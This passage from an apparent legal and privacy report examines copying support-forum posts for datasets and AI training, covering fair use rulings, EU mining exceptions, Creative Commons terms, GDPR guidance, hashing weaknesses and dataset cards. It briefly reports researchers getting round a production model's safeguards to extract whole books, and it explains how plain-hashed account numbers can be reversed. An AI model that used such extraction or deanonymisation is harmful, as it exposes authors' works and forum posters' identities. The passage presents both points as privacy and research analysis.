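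The same rule is at issue in the music publishers' suit against Anthropic over song lyrics. Anthropic told Judge Eumi Lee that the GitHub decision supports throwing out the claim under that rule, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026), on a site that tracks AI copyright cases. Lee had set a hearing for 21 October 2026 on both sides' requests for judgment without trial.

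### Training a model

US courts have decided three main cases about fair use and AI training, and a fourth is close to a decision.

| Case | What the company used | What it built | Outcome on fair use | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Westlaw headnotes | A legal search engine, not generative AI | Not fair | Third Circuit upheld the ruling, September 2026 |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Books, some of them pirated | Claude models | Training fair; library of pirated books not fair | Settled |
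| Kadrey v. Meta | Thirteen authors' books | Llama models | Fair, for lack of evidence of market harm | Trial scheduled on other issues |
| In re OpenAI | Books and news articles | GPT models | No decision yet | Both sides have asked for judgment without trial |

In June 2025, Judge Alsup, who also decided X's case against Bright Data, ruled in Bartz that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies wasn't. He judged how Anthropic used the books separately from how it obtained them, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. The ruling on pirated copies should worry a forum collector only a little, since a public thread isn't a pirated copy.

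Sag thinks that whether a developer had lawful access to the material may be relevant to fair use's market factor in some circumstances. That factor might therefore matter more to someone who bypassed a login or a bot check.

Two days after Bartz, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but more reluctantly. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found Meta's use of the books highly transformative, so the plaintiffs could win only with strong evidence of harm to the market for their books, and they had none. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, interprets the ruling to mean that training is usually not fair use and that Meta won because of "poor lawyering" on the other side. A later plaintiff with better evidence could therefore win before the same judge.

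According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not*, the trial judge in Ross found that two fair use factors, the nature of the headnotes and the amount used, favoured Ross, while the other two, purpose and market effect, favoured Thomson Reuters, which won. Copying factual text and keeping the copy private therefore doesn't guarantee fair use.

Contractors had used the headnotes to write legal questions for about 25,000 training memos. Each memo paired a question with four to six passages from court opinions, labelled by how well they answered it. Ross trained its search engine on the memos, then advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched. According to TechSpot, Montgomery-Reeves called the use "minimally transformative at best" because training was only a step towards a rival product.

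Ross was the first US appeals decision on AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). But Montgomery-Reeves stressed that Ross's system wasn't generative. It found existing passages in court opinions rather than writing new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect the pending AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately.

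The largest of those cases is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling about a dozen combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including suits by the Authors Guild and The New York Times. The parties asked him in September to decide fair use without a trial. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Stein had not ruled by 11 November.

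How much these cases help someone who copies forum posts depends on why they copy them. A company that adds posts to the training data of a general-purpose model is in a position more like Anthropic's or Meta's. In *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026), Morrison Foerster saw a consensus developing among judges that such training is highly transformative. A poster who sued would need evidence of harm to the market for their post, which is harder to find for a forum post than for a novel.

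A company that copies a vendor's forum to build a competing support chatbot looks more like Ross. But the vendor would struggle to use the Ross decision, because it doesn't own its customers' answers the way Thomson Reuters owned its headnotes. The volunteers who wrote the answers do own them, but they don't sell support. The decision would be most useful to a vendor whose own engineers wrote many of the answers, such as LLBLGen Pro, because a rival that trained on the engineers' answers would be using the vendor's text to compete with it.

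The strongest argument for posters is probably that a market for forum posts already exists. Copyright Alliance contends that licensing deals for AI training are evidence of real losses when a developer doesn't pay, and Stack Overflow's agreement with OpenAI is such a deal. Sag replies that licences which only grant access or avoid a lawsuit don't establish a broader market, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. Stack Overflow sold access to an interface, which fits Sag's description of an access licence well. Its contributors earned nothing from the sale, so it is also hard to say that another developer's copying cost them a fee.

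Posters might instead argue that a chatbot trained on their answers replaces the forum. That harm may be real, but it falls on the forum and its readers, and no single answer causes it. Sag objects similarly to claims that AI output dilutes the market for books, arguing that individual copyrights are poorly suited to addressing collective harms.

### The two mining exceptions in EU law

EU law has no general fair use defence, but it has two exceptions for text and data mining. The 2019 copyright directive defines this as automated analysis of text and data to produce information such as patterns and trends.

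One exception lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries, mine text and data for scientific research. They may keep their copies securely to verify their results. Contracts can't override this exception, and rightsholders can't opt out of it.

The other exception lets anyone, including companies, mine for any purpose. They may keep copies only as long as the mining requires, and the exception doesn't apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right to mine. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable. The directive's preamble gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples, so a forum's terms can, in principle, count as a reservation.

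A forum's terms may not be enough to opt most of its posts out of mining. The directive gives the right to opt out to rightsholders, who for most posts are the customers, and nothing in the Discourse template clearly authorises the operator to reserve mining rights on their behalf. The operator can reserve rights in its own staff's posts, and perhaps in the forum as a database, but a court might not extend this to the rest. Customers can't edit the forum's terms or its robots.txt file to reserve their own rights.

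The terms may also not mention mining. The template's ban on automated access restricts how a visitor reads the site, whereas OpenAI's ban on extracting data is closer to an opt-out from mining. An operator that wants an effective opt-out should name text and data mining in its terms and ask posters to authorise the reservation when they sign up.

The last difficulty is whether ordinary prose is machine-readable. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that had published a large dataset for training image models, over a photo from an agency whose website forbade automated downloading in plain English. In December 2025 the higher regional court in Hamburg rejected his appeal and held that the mining exceptions covered the dataset, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026) records. The court was not convinced that software available in 2021,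 when LAION made its copies, could have understood the agency's ban. This defence gets weaker each year, since current language models can easily read a page of terms. A vendor would still be safer adding a rule to robots.txt, or the signal that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to support.

Neither exception lets a collector publish what it has mined. LAION's dataset contained links to images and descriptions of them, not the images themselves. Julep published the text, so in the EU it would need permission from the posters or some other exception.

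The law on training is less settled. EU rules for general-purpose AI require developers to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, which suggests that lawmakers expected the wider exception to cover training. But in November 2025 a Munich court found that song lyrics were "reproducibly included" in OpenAI's models, and that the mining exceptions didn't cover this. A model is much less likely to memorize a support answer word for word if it appears once in the training data than it is to memorize a famous lyric, but it might memorize a template reply that staff paste into hundreds of threads.

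### What a Creative Commons licence asks for

Posters on some older Discourse forums have already given everyone permission to copy their posts under the old default licence, BY-NC-SA 3.0. Copiers must credit the author by name or pseudonym, link to the licence and say if they changed the text. The licence forbids copying primarily for commercial advantage or payment. A company may still share posts for a non-commercial purpose, because the ban depends on the use rather than the user.

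Some posters want fewer restrictions on the reuse of their posts. In *What's the rationale behind the choice of the current User Content License*, a member of the forum for Jupyter, an open-source programming tool, was happy to put their own posts in the public domain. A collector may rely on that offer for that member's posts, but not for anyone else's.

The same-licence condition applies to adaptations, such as translations or reworded posts. If Kulyabin and colleagues had taken their automation threads from a forum with this licence, their lightly reworded comments would have been adaptations. Under the licence, a table of unchanged posts is a collection. The posts keep their licence, but the collector can choose another one for its own labels and code.

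These conditions apply only if the collector needs permission. The licence expressly does not limit fair use or similar exceptions, so a researcher whose copying counts as fair use can ignore the non-commercial condition, and an AI company whose fair use defence succeeds doesn't need to credit anyone.

If a developer does need the licence, its conditions are hard to meet with a model. The developer could publish a list of sources, but readers of the model's answers couldn't tell which posters contributed to them. A paid chatbot would almost certainly break the non-commercial condition. The same-licence condition would matter only if the model itself counted as an adaptation of the posts, which no court appears to have decided for a Creative Commons licence. The argument that it does would be strongest for a model that can reproduce the posts word for word.

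### A dataset of 10,000 posts under the wrong licence

Suppose a collector copies 10,000 posts from a vendor forum that uses the old Discourse default. Customers wrote 9,200 of them and the vendor's employees wrote 800. The collector adds sentiment labels, deletes the usernames and links, and uploads the table under the MIT licence, with a note that companies may use it commercially.

The collector has broken at least three terms of the BY-NC-SA licence. It credits nobody, doesn't link to the original licence, and offers the posts under the MIT licence, although BY-NC-SA forbids sublicensing. The MIT licence is valid for the sentiment labels but not for the posts. The collector may also have broken the non-commercial condition, particularly if the dataset advertises a paid service. It hasn't broken the same-licence condition if it left the posts' wording unchanged, because the table is then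 a collection rather than an adaptation.

Under version 3.0 of the licence, a breach ends the collector's permission automatically. Version 4.0 restores permission if the collector fixes the breach within 30 days of discovering it, but version 3.0 has no such rule. Correcting the label might therefore not restore the collector's rights, and the safest course would be to ask the posters for permission again.

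Each customer can claim infringement of their own posts, if those posts are original enough. The vendor can claim infringement of the 800 posts that its employees wrote, but not of the other 9,200. Creative Commons can't sue because it isn't a party to the licences that people grant using its texts. Most customers would never find out about the copying, and those who did would face the costs of registration and a lawyer for a claim worth very little. A takedown notice to the site that hosts the dataset would be much cheaper and doesn't require registration.

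A company that downloads the table doesn't get permission for commercial use, even if it believes the label, because under BY-NC-SA each recipient gets a licence directly from the authors, on their terms. Believing the label in good faith isn't a defence to infringement, though it can reduce the damages. The company couldn't easily recover those damages from the collector, since the MIT licence disclaims any warranty that the material is free of other people's rights.

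The outcome depends mostly on how the company uses the posts next. If it prints 300 of them in a paid troubleshooting guide, it will have trouble finding a defence. If it trains a general-purpose model on them in the US, it may win on fair use despite the wrong label. If it trains the model in the EU, it would need to check for an opt-out, but the table no longer shows which forum the posts came from.

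The collector could have avoided most of this by keeping BY-NC-SA on the text, linking each post to its page and using the MIT licence only for its own columns. Credit would then identify the posts' authors, including those who would prefer not to be found. BY-NC-SA partly allows for this by requiring a collector to remove an author's name from a collection, as far as practicable, if the author asks.

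## Whether posters can be identified, and what data protection law requires

Data protection law protects the people a post is about, usually its author and sometimes a colleague or client, whereas copyright protects the post's wording. Data protection law can therefore cover a reply too short for copyright, and a poster can complain to a regulator without registering anything or hiring a lawyer. The law applies only if somebody could work out who these people are, so a collector may hope to avoid it by removing names.

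### How to find an author in Julep's table

On the card for *OpenAI Community Posts*, Julep wrote that it had tried to anonymise personal information where possible and had replaced account numbers with SHA-256 hashes. SHA-256 is a public formula that turns any input into a fixed-length code, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same input always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to run the formula backwards. Readers of the table see a code instead of an account number, but the code is the same on every post by that account.

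The codes hide very little because each row links to the original post. Deleting the two address columns would not have fixed this, because each row also has the discussion's number, and Julep's write-up explains how to turn that number into an address. The title, text and posting time, which is recorded to the millisecond, can also be used to find the page. To hide the authors, Julep would have had to remove most of what lets a reader check a row.

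The codes would be easy to reverse even without those columns. Julep's notebook shows that the account numbers were ordinary whole numbers before hashing, and Discourse assigns them in order as people join. Chen and colleagues counted 722,389 accounts on the forum in 2024, so somebody could hash every number from one to a million in a few seconds on a laptop, then match the results to Julep's codes to recover the account numbers. The forum's ".json" pages show each poster's account number next to their username.

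A secret key would prevent this kind of guessing, but the card doesn't mention one. If Julep used one without saying so, the codes are more secure than they appear, though the addresses still identify the authors.

### What a secret key fixes

In *HackerSignal*, Ampel and Samtani (2026) published a collection of 7.45 million documents about computer security, most of them posts from hacker and security forums. They replaced author IDs with a keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the input before hashing it, and did not publish the key. An outsider therefore can't recover the IDs by hashing every possible account number and looking for matches. The codes also differ by forum, so a person who uses the same name on two forums gets two unrelated codes.

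Despite the key, Ampel and Samtani can still reverse their own codes, and each code still groups all of an author's posts on a forum. For the Discourse forums in the collection, they withheld the text of posts but published the thread identifiers, posting times, text lengths and a hash of each text. Somebody could open the thread, find the post from that minute and read the username, although the release terms forbid deanonymising forum users.

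Withholding the text has one clear advantage over Julep's approach, because the published dataset doesn't preserve the words of a message that the poster later deletes from the forum.

| Measure | What it prevents | How a reader might still find the author |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the usernames | Reading names in the table | Open the post's address or search for its wording |
| Plain hash of the account number | Seeing the number at a glance | Hash every possible number |
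| Keyed hash with a secret key | Guessing the number | Use the address, the wording or the author's other posts |
| New random code in each thread | Following an author across threads | Use the address or the wording |
| Remove addresses, post numbers, titles and exact times | Opening the page directly | Search for the wording |
| Reword the text | Searching for exact phrases | Search by meaning or for rare details |

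Many studies don't need a code for each author. Julep's notebook uses the account numbers to count users, but Julep could have counted them first and then deleted the column. Giving each poster a new random code in every thread would still let readers see who answered whom. It would not let them study how one person's questions changed over the years, but many posters would mind that kind of tracking.

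### What support posts reveal

Removing every route back to the forum may still not be enough, because people who need help include details that strangers can use to solve their problem. These can include:

- error logs, which often print folder paths that contain the person's login name
- account details, such as the plan they pay for, a billing dispute or a suspension
- access keys that they forgot to remove from their code
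- faults in an employer's or client's systems
- health information, such as a blind user's explanation of why a screen reader fails

Some threads that Hou and colleagues describe reveal a lot about the people who posted them. Developers reported that attackers had taken over their accounts, created organisations that charged the victim's payment method, and reduced the real owner to a "Reader" with no control over billing. The researchers suspected that leaked keys were the cause. An employer or client who recognised the poster would learn that they may have mishandled a key. Others asked about a financial tool connected to QuickBooks accounts, or complained that OpenAI had removed their custom GPT for breaking its policies.

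Most of these posts wouldn't identify their author on their own. The risk grows when a code links posts by the same person. Suppose one post mentions a dental software company, another a city, and another a talk the author gave last week. None of them names the author, but together they probably fit only one person.

This puts frequent helpers at much greater risk than people who post once. In Hou and colleagues' copy, the 75 accounts with the highest trust level wrote roughly 340 posts each. If one of those posts identifies its author, the code links that name to all the others. The posting times also show roughly when the person works, sleeps and goes on holiday.

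A secret key would do little to protect these 75 people, because their post counts could help identify them. Discourse forums show how active their members are, so a reader could compare the codes that appear most often with the best-known regulars. Some regulars would welcome the credit, but the file also reveals their own requests for help.

### When posts count as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, and the UK has a very similar law. The GDPR also applies to some collectors outside the EU, including those who monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. Whether copying a forum once counts as monitoring is debatable.

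The most detailed guidance for collectors is *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. The EDPB adopted the guidelines as a draft on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October. They cover private organisations that scrape data to train generative AI, or train it on data somebody else has scraped. They don't cover companies that only hold datasets for others, but the GDPR still applies to those companies.

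Personal data is information about a person whom somebody could identify, directly or indirectly, by any means they are reasonably likely to use. This includes usernames and posts that can be traced to a username, even if the poster put them online. Data protection law doesn't cover anonymous data, but it usually covers pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names.

The EDPB adopted separate guidelines on anonymisation on the same day. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, summarises the test as three criteria: nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer things about the person. If data fails any of these, its holder must examine the risk of identification more closely, though the data isn't automatically personal. Julep's table fails the first two, since each code isolates one account and each address links to a public page, which the holder could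 open with one click to check the risk.

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided, in EDPS v SRB, that pseudonymised data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key without being personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone. IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), from Malta's data protection regulator, notes that the new anonymisation guidelines take the ruling into account. The ruling might help a company that received only reworded posts with secretly keyed codes, but not one that downloaded Julep's table, because that company could identify the posters as easily as Julep could.

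### Legitimate interest and its three conditions

Under the GDPR, anyone who uses personal data needs one of six legal grounds. The EDPB thinks consent, the best known of these, will rarely work for scraping, because the scraper has no relationship with the people whose data it collects and usually can't reach them all. It adds that people don't consent to scraping by posting in public, and that the lack of a robots.txt file on a site doesn't count as their consent either. The Hacker News argument that nothing remains to consent to therefore doesn't provide a legal ground in the EU.

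Most private collectors therefore rely on legitimate interest. Kyi and colleagues found that business owners and developers sometimes treated it as a fallback for when users refused consent, but it has three conditions of its own:

1. The collector has an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real, rather than speculative.
2. The collector needs the personal data to pursue it, and no equally effective method would intrude less on people.
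3. The interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh the collector's interest.

The third condition, the balancing test, depends partly on what people can reasonably expect. In one of the EDPB's examples, a freely accessible site has no rule against scraping and tells its users that scraping may happen, so they can expect it. In another, a site uses robots.txt and tests for bots, and promises not to allow AI training on its users' content, so they can't reasonably expect a third party to train on what they upload.

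An operator's rules can therefore matter even when they don't bind the collector as a contract. If OpenAI told forum members that it blocked scrapers, a collector who bypassed the block would find it harder to pass the balancing test. The rule would count because it shaped what members expected, so a ban that few of them had read would probably count for less. The EDPB also tells AI developers to exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping through technical measures.

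The EDPB also suggests leaving out personal data that a site sends to a scraper but doesn't show to ordinary users, such as timestamps or access statistics from a technical interface. This suggestion fits Discourse forums closely. Hou and colleagues' crawl, for example, recorded how many people had read each post. Posters can expect strangers to read their answers, but probably don't know that the forum also provides a file of statistics about each one.

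The guidelines focus on generative AI, whereas Julep was measuring mood. But IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that parts of the guidelines would also apply to scraping that assesses consumer sentiment. That seems right, because the three conditions come from the GDPR and apply to any purpose.

### Telling people, and letting them object

A collector who gets personal data from somewhere other than the person it concerns must normally tell that person within a month, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EDPB says a collector should weigh the effort of telling people against the effect on them of not being told, considering how many people there are, how old the data is and what safeguards are in place.

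It gives two examples that resemble forums:

- A developer collects a very large amount of text from social media and discussion forums, going back 20 years and without direct identifiers. A public notice is enough, along with other safeguards.
- A developer collects posts from a closed group of 5,000 people over the last two years, with their full names and email addresses. It must tell each person.

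Julep's case falls between them. Its dataset covers 21,419 people, which is a lot to contact, but the posts were at most three years old and Julep had the usernames. Discourse lets members send each other private messages, though OpenAI would probably have treated 21,419 identical ones as spam. Julep could make a reasonable case for a public notice instead of individual messages. Its weak safeguards would count against that case, because they make it more important for posters to know their posts were collected.

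A public notice has to state what data the collector has, where it came from, why the collector is using it, on what legal ground, and what rights people have. Julep's card covers some of this by naming the forum and the categories it copied. The EDPB also recommends a searchable list of the scraped web addresses, so people can check whether a collector has copied a site they use. Such a list works best for large training collections. For a single forum, a thread there would reach more of the people concerned.

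People can object to a use of their data based on legitimate interest, and the collector must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. They can also ask for erasure. The collector should tell everyone who received the data about an erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A company that has published a dataset publicly often doesn't know who has downloaded it.

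Replacing names with codes can make these requests harder to carry out. If a poster gives Julep an account number, Julep can hash it and find all of that poster's rows. Ampel and Samtani can do the same with their key. A collector who used random codes and kept no list of which code belongs to whom can't find the rows without more information from the poster, and the GDPR does not require collectors to keep identifying details just to answer these requests. The poster would have to send links to their own posts, including any they want forgotten.

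Mood labels raise a smaller problem, because a guess that a named customer was angry is also personal data, and the customer could ask the collector to correct it.

### What researchers may do

The GDPR relaxes several rules for scientific research and statistics if researchers use safeguards such as pseudonymisation. They may reuse data collected for another purpose. They have a stronger claim to the disproportionate-effort exception, which the EDPB warns other collectors not to rely on routinely. They may also refuse an erasure request if complying would seriously damage the research.

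Hou and colleagues' classification of developers' problems would fit these provisions well. Julep is a harder case because it was a company studying another company's customers, and it also wanted attention for its own product. UK law is more favourable to companies here, since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 counts commercial work as scientific research if it could reasonably be described as scientific. EU governments have also discussed the definition of scientific research, including in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026).

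These provisions make research easier, but researchers still need a legal ground and must collect only the personal data they need, a rule called data minimisation. A researcher who keeps usernames "in case they are useful" would break that rule, just as a company would.

### New guidance in the UK and a reform in the EU

The UK's regulator, the Information Commission, published its expectations for developers of generative AI on 8 October 2026, along with commitments it had obtained from the largest model providers. In *Mind the gap*, Jameson compares them with the EDPB's draft. The two broadly agree but differ in practical details, including the documents they require and how they treat sensitive data. A collector who works in both the UK and the EU will need to check both.

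EU law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. One amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily count just because somebody could use it to identify a person. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council kept the existing definition and added rules on pseudonymisation.

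The rules on pseudonymisation could matter a lot to people who publish forum datasets. Tar (2026) reported in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* that, under a September draft, pseudonymised data would not be personal for an organisation unable to identify the individual. The Council of the EU (2026) had earlier added a paragraph about passing such data on or making it available to others. Rules like these might help a collector who uses a secret key and removes every link, but they would not help with a table like Julep's.

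The package also covers AI training. The interest group EAIF (2026) says the Commission's proposal confirms that developers may rely on legitimate interest, subject to the balancing test, extra safeguards and a right to object that developers can't override. That right would be stronger than the one posters have now, since a developer can currently refuse an objection if it has compelling reasons. The privacy group noyb objected to the Council's position in *AI* (2026), calling the result "massive loopholes for AI".

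None of this is law yet. Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its position. In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the changes as planned.

### Counting complaints and training a model

Suppose two collectors in the EU copy the same vendor forum. One wants to report which faults customers complain about most, and the other wants to add the posts to the training data of a general-purpose model.

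| | Counting complaints | Training a model |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | Finding faults in a product | Building an assistant, which the EDPB accepts as a possible legitimate interest |
| Need for personal data | Needs the text for a while, but no usernames | Needs a lot of text, but hardly ever the identity of the writer |
| Effect on posters | Small if only totals come out | Larger, since the model may repeat or infer personal details |
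| Objection | Delete the post and count again | Easy before training, hard afterwards |
| Likely result | Passes | May pass with strong safeguards |

The count easily passes the test if the collector keeps the posts private and deletes them when the work is finished. Publishing the full table is a separate use and must be tested separately. Julep could say that it wanted others to build on its data, which is a real interest. It would have trouble with the second condition, because it could have achieved much of the same purpose by publishing charts and sharing the full posts only with people who agreed to protect them.

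The outcome is less certain for training. The EDPB describes a text model that would generally pass. Its developer uses only freely accessible pages that people have clearly made public and leaves out copyrighted material whose owners have objected to mining. The developer also limits memorisation, lists its sources and helps people exercise their rights. A developer using forum posts could meet these conditions, but would need to do more than download the posts. Access keys, email addresses and phone numbers have recognisable formats, so a filter can remove most of them. Kulyabin and colleagues combined such a filter with rewording for their automation forum. A filter of this kind will miss a sentence about an employer's failed security audit.

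Both collectors face stricter rules on sensitive data. The GDPR prohibits using information about health, religion, political opinions and similar subjects unless a specific exception applies. The EDPB thinks developers who accidentally collect small amounts of it may have some leeway, by analogy with a court ruling on search engines. To qualify, they must have tried to exclude it, and they must delete any they find and stop the model from revealing it.

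That leeway doesn't cover people who look for such data on purpose. If the GDPR applied to Haque and Csallner, who searched for accessibility complaints from blind and low-vision users, they would need another exception, perhaps the research provisions or the one for information that people have obviously made public themselves. The rule seems strict for a project meant to help those users, but the same search could also produce a list of disabled developers.

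### What models remember, and what erasure can achieve

A language model doesn't keep a copy of its training text in the ordinary sense, but it can learn some passages well enough to repeat them, which researchers call memorisation. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that the largest models tested had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few famous ones, including the first Harry Potter novel, almost entirely. In *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026), researchers extracted long passages from commercial models, and one model reproduced whole books almost word for word after they got round its safeguards.

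The risk is lower for support posts, which appear far less often in training data than famous books do, but nobody seems to have published a test on vendor forum posts.

Repetition is easier to introduce by accident than it seems. Julep's table contains the text of each post twice and repeats a discussion's title on every row, and replies on Discourse often quote earlier posts. A developer who trained on the raw table would therefore show the model the same sentences several times, and might add more copies from a general web archive. The EDPB recommends removing duplicates as one safeguard. Regular posters are probably most at risk, since some of them paste the same answer into many threads.

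Models also pose risks beyond repeating posts exactly. The EDPB warns that they can infer new facts about people by combining what they have learned, and that a model connected to a web search tool might identify people who wanted to stay anonymous. Such a system has much more information about a regular with 340 posts than about someone who asked one question.

The right to erasure is much less useful after training. The EDPB acknowledges that, with current technology, developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model. *Regulating the Irreversible* (National Law Review, 2026) calls this acknowledgement unusually candid. In an earlier opinion, from 2024, the board decided that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. If the chance is insignificant, the right to erasure may not apply to the model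 at all.

Otherwise the developer has only imperfect options. It can retrain the model without the post, which is far too expensive for one request. It can filter the model's output, but a filter that blocks a person's name usually has to store that name. The EDPB hopes that machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of particular data from a finished model, will eventually guarantee deletion. In the meantime, the developer can at least delete the post from its dataset so that the next model isn't trained on it.

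Posters therefore need to object before training starts. The EDPB suggests an opt-out list for this, although people who left the forum years ago would probably never hear of it. Someone who pasted an access key can still cancel it, which makes any memorised copy useless, but they have no similar way to make a memorised complaint about their employer harmless.

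## How forum datasets are documented, shared and withdrawn

Posters can object effectively only if they know that a dataset exists, what it contains and whom to write to. Collectors rarely contact posters, who mostly depend on the dataset card for this information. How widely the collector shares the data determines who can check the research and whether the collector can still withdraw a post.

### What a datasheet asks

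The idea behind dataset cards comes from electronics. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) noted that every electronic component comes with a datasheet of its characteristics, test results and recommended uses, while machine learning had no standard way to document data. They wrote a list of questions about why a dataset was made, how it was collected and labelled, and how it is distributed and maintained.

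"Datasheets for Datasets" recommends that creators read all its questions before collecting anything, because an answer may change the plan. For example, a team that sees the question about notifying people before it starts collecting can still announce its project on the forum, rather than having to report in the datasheet that it told nobody.

For a copy of a support forum, the most important questions are probably these:

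- Can anyone identify a person from the data, alone or combined with other data?
- Did the people in the data know about the collection and agree to it, and can they withdraw?
- Have third parties put restrictions on the data? (A forum's terms belong here.)
- For which tasks should nobody use the data?
- Whom can people contact, and will older versions stay available?

An early draft of the questions in "Datasheets for Datasets" had a section on law and ethics. When Gebru and colleagues tested the questions with product teams at two large US technology companies, the teams tended to skip that section, so the researchers moved its questions into the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about compliance with questions of fact. Posters can check the answer to "Did you notify the people concerned?", but "Did you comply with data protection law?" calls for a legal opinion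 that few collectors would put in writing.

One weakness of datasheets is that the people who made the dataset also write them. Gebru and colleagues don't present datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains, and they accept that datasheets may expose an organisation to legal risk. Forum collectors face this risk because an honest answer about the forum's terms may amount to admitting a breach, so the easiest response is to leave the answer out.

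A card for a forum dataset should also record which version of the terms applied on the day of collection, ideally with a copy. OpenAI replaced its terms shortly before Julep finished collecting, and the Rust forum's licence depends on the date of each post. Ethics guidance from the University of Cambridge suggests that research groups record the source, origin, terms and consent for each dataset they use repeatedly. It adds that "on the internet" is not an adequate description of where the personal data came from.

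Datasheets are well known, but researchers cite them more reliably than collectors fill them in. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* gives two signs that datasheets are popular.

 

According to the 2025 paper, datasheets and model cards, their equivalent for AI models, have each been cited more than 2,000 times, and people use model cards on Hugging Face. The citation counts don't measure how many datasets have a datasheet. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that no training dataset should enter a registry without one.

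### Julep's card against the list

Julep's card covers the basics well, giving the forum, the categories Julep copied, the end date and the reason for collecting the posts.

The card's field descriptions don't match the table. They still include the username column that Julep had dropped, and they omit six columns, four for tags and two for topics. They also describe the accepted-answer column as a yes-or-no value, although it holds numbers. A poster who read only the card could reasonably conclude that the table contained usernames.

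Julep states no licence on the card for *OpenAI Community Posts*, and the file listing shows no licence file. A company therefore has no stated permission to reuse even the sentiment labels, which are Julep's own work. The card also doesn't cover the forum's terms, notice or consent, or how Julep collected the posts. Julep described its script in a separate write-up, but the card doesn't link to it.

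The card names Julep as the curator but gives no contact address and no way to ask for removal. Datasets on Hugging Face have a community page for discussion, so a poster who found the dataset could ask there.

Julep says in *OpenAI Community Posts* that it hashed the account numbers "to preserve user identification", presumably meaning that readers could still tell which posts came from the same account. Every row also links to the original post, so the hashing doesn't prevent readers from finding out which account wrote it.

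The card also doesn't name the model that labelled each post's mood or the one that computed the embeddings. Embeddings from different models aren't comparable, so a researcher who wants to search the posts by meaning must first find out which embedding model Julep used.

The card also suggests using the mood labels to find discussions that need a moderator's attention, and it excludes no uses. A moderator who used them this way would be relying on labels that Julep had not reported checking.

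### Three other datasets

Other collectors have documented more, though none of the three datasets compared here comes from an ordinary support forum. HackerSignal, Ampel and Samtani's computer security dataset, comes closest because some of its posts are from Discourse forums, including one run by Hack The Box, a company that sells hacking practice.

In *Extracting and Verifying Illicit Bitcoin Addresses from Underground Forum Discussions*, Amadou, Legout and colleagues (2026) searched 42 million posts on HackForums, a large hacking forum, and published a list of 2,438 payment addresses they had linked to crime. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) published 93,695 records of people using a scraping tool. Each record includes the web page text the tool read, so the dataset contains other people's words, like a copy of a forum.

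| | Julep | Ampel and Samtani | Amadou and colleagues | Brach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Dates | End date only | Collected January to April 2026 | Forum copy of 4 September 2024 | April to September 2025 |
| Method | Not on the card | Given for each source, with code | Described in full, with code | Described in full |
| Source's terms | None | Summarised for each source | A signed data-use agreement | Left to the tool's users |
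| Licence | None | CC BY 4.0 for metadata; each source's terms for text | None in the paper | Apache 2.0, not covering the original pages |
| Personal data | Names dropped, links kept | Names replaced with codes | No usernames or post text | Measured and left in |
| Excluded uses | None | Listed | None in the paper | None, but a warning about misuse |
| Removal | None | Procedure in a separate file | None in the paper | Email address and deadlines |

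A long dataset card can still contain errors. The HackerSignal card and paper both give a total of 7,447,646 documents, but they divide it differently. The card lists 150,916 official descriptions of security flaws, while the paper lists 340,536. The card also sorts 27 sources by how much data it releases from each, although it counts 64 sources elsewhere. Ampel and Samtani may have grouped several forums under one heading, but the card doesn't explain the difference.

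Amadou and colleagues published no usernames, but their dataset could still harm someone. Each row lists a payment address that a single expert judged to belong to criminal activity, and the paper gives no way to request a correction if an address was included by mistake.

Documentation can also conflict with privacy. Because Kulyabin and colleagues withheld the name of their automation forum, readers can't look up its terms. The team could have described the relevant terms without naming the forum.

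### Sharing everything, or only pointers

Julep let anyone download the full text. This approach is the best for checking, because a critic, a journalist or the vendor can inspect every row without asking, but the worst for a poster who deletes a message, because the download is under two gigabytes and anyone can keep it indefinitely.

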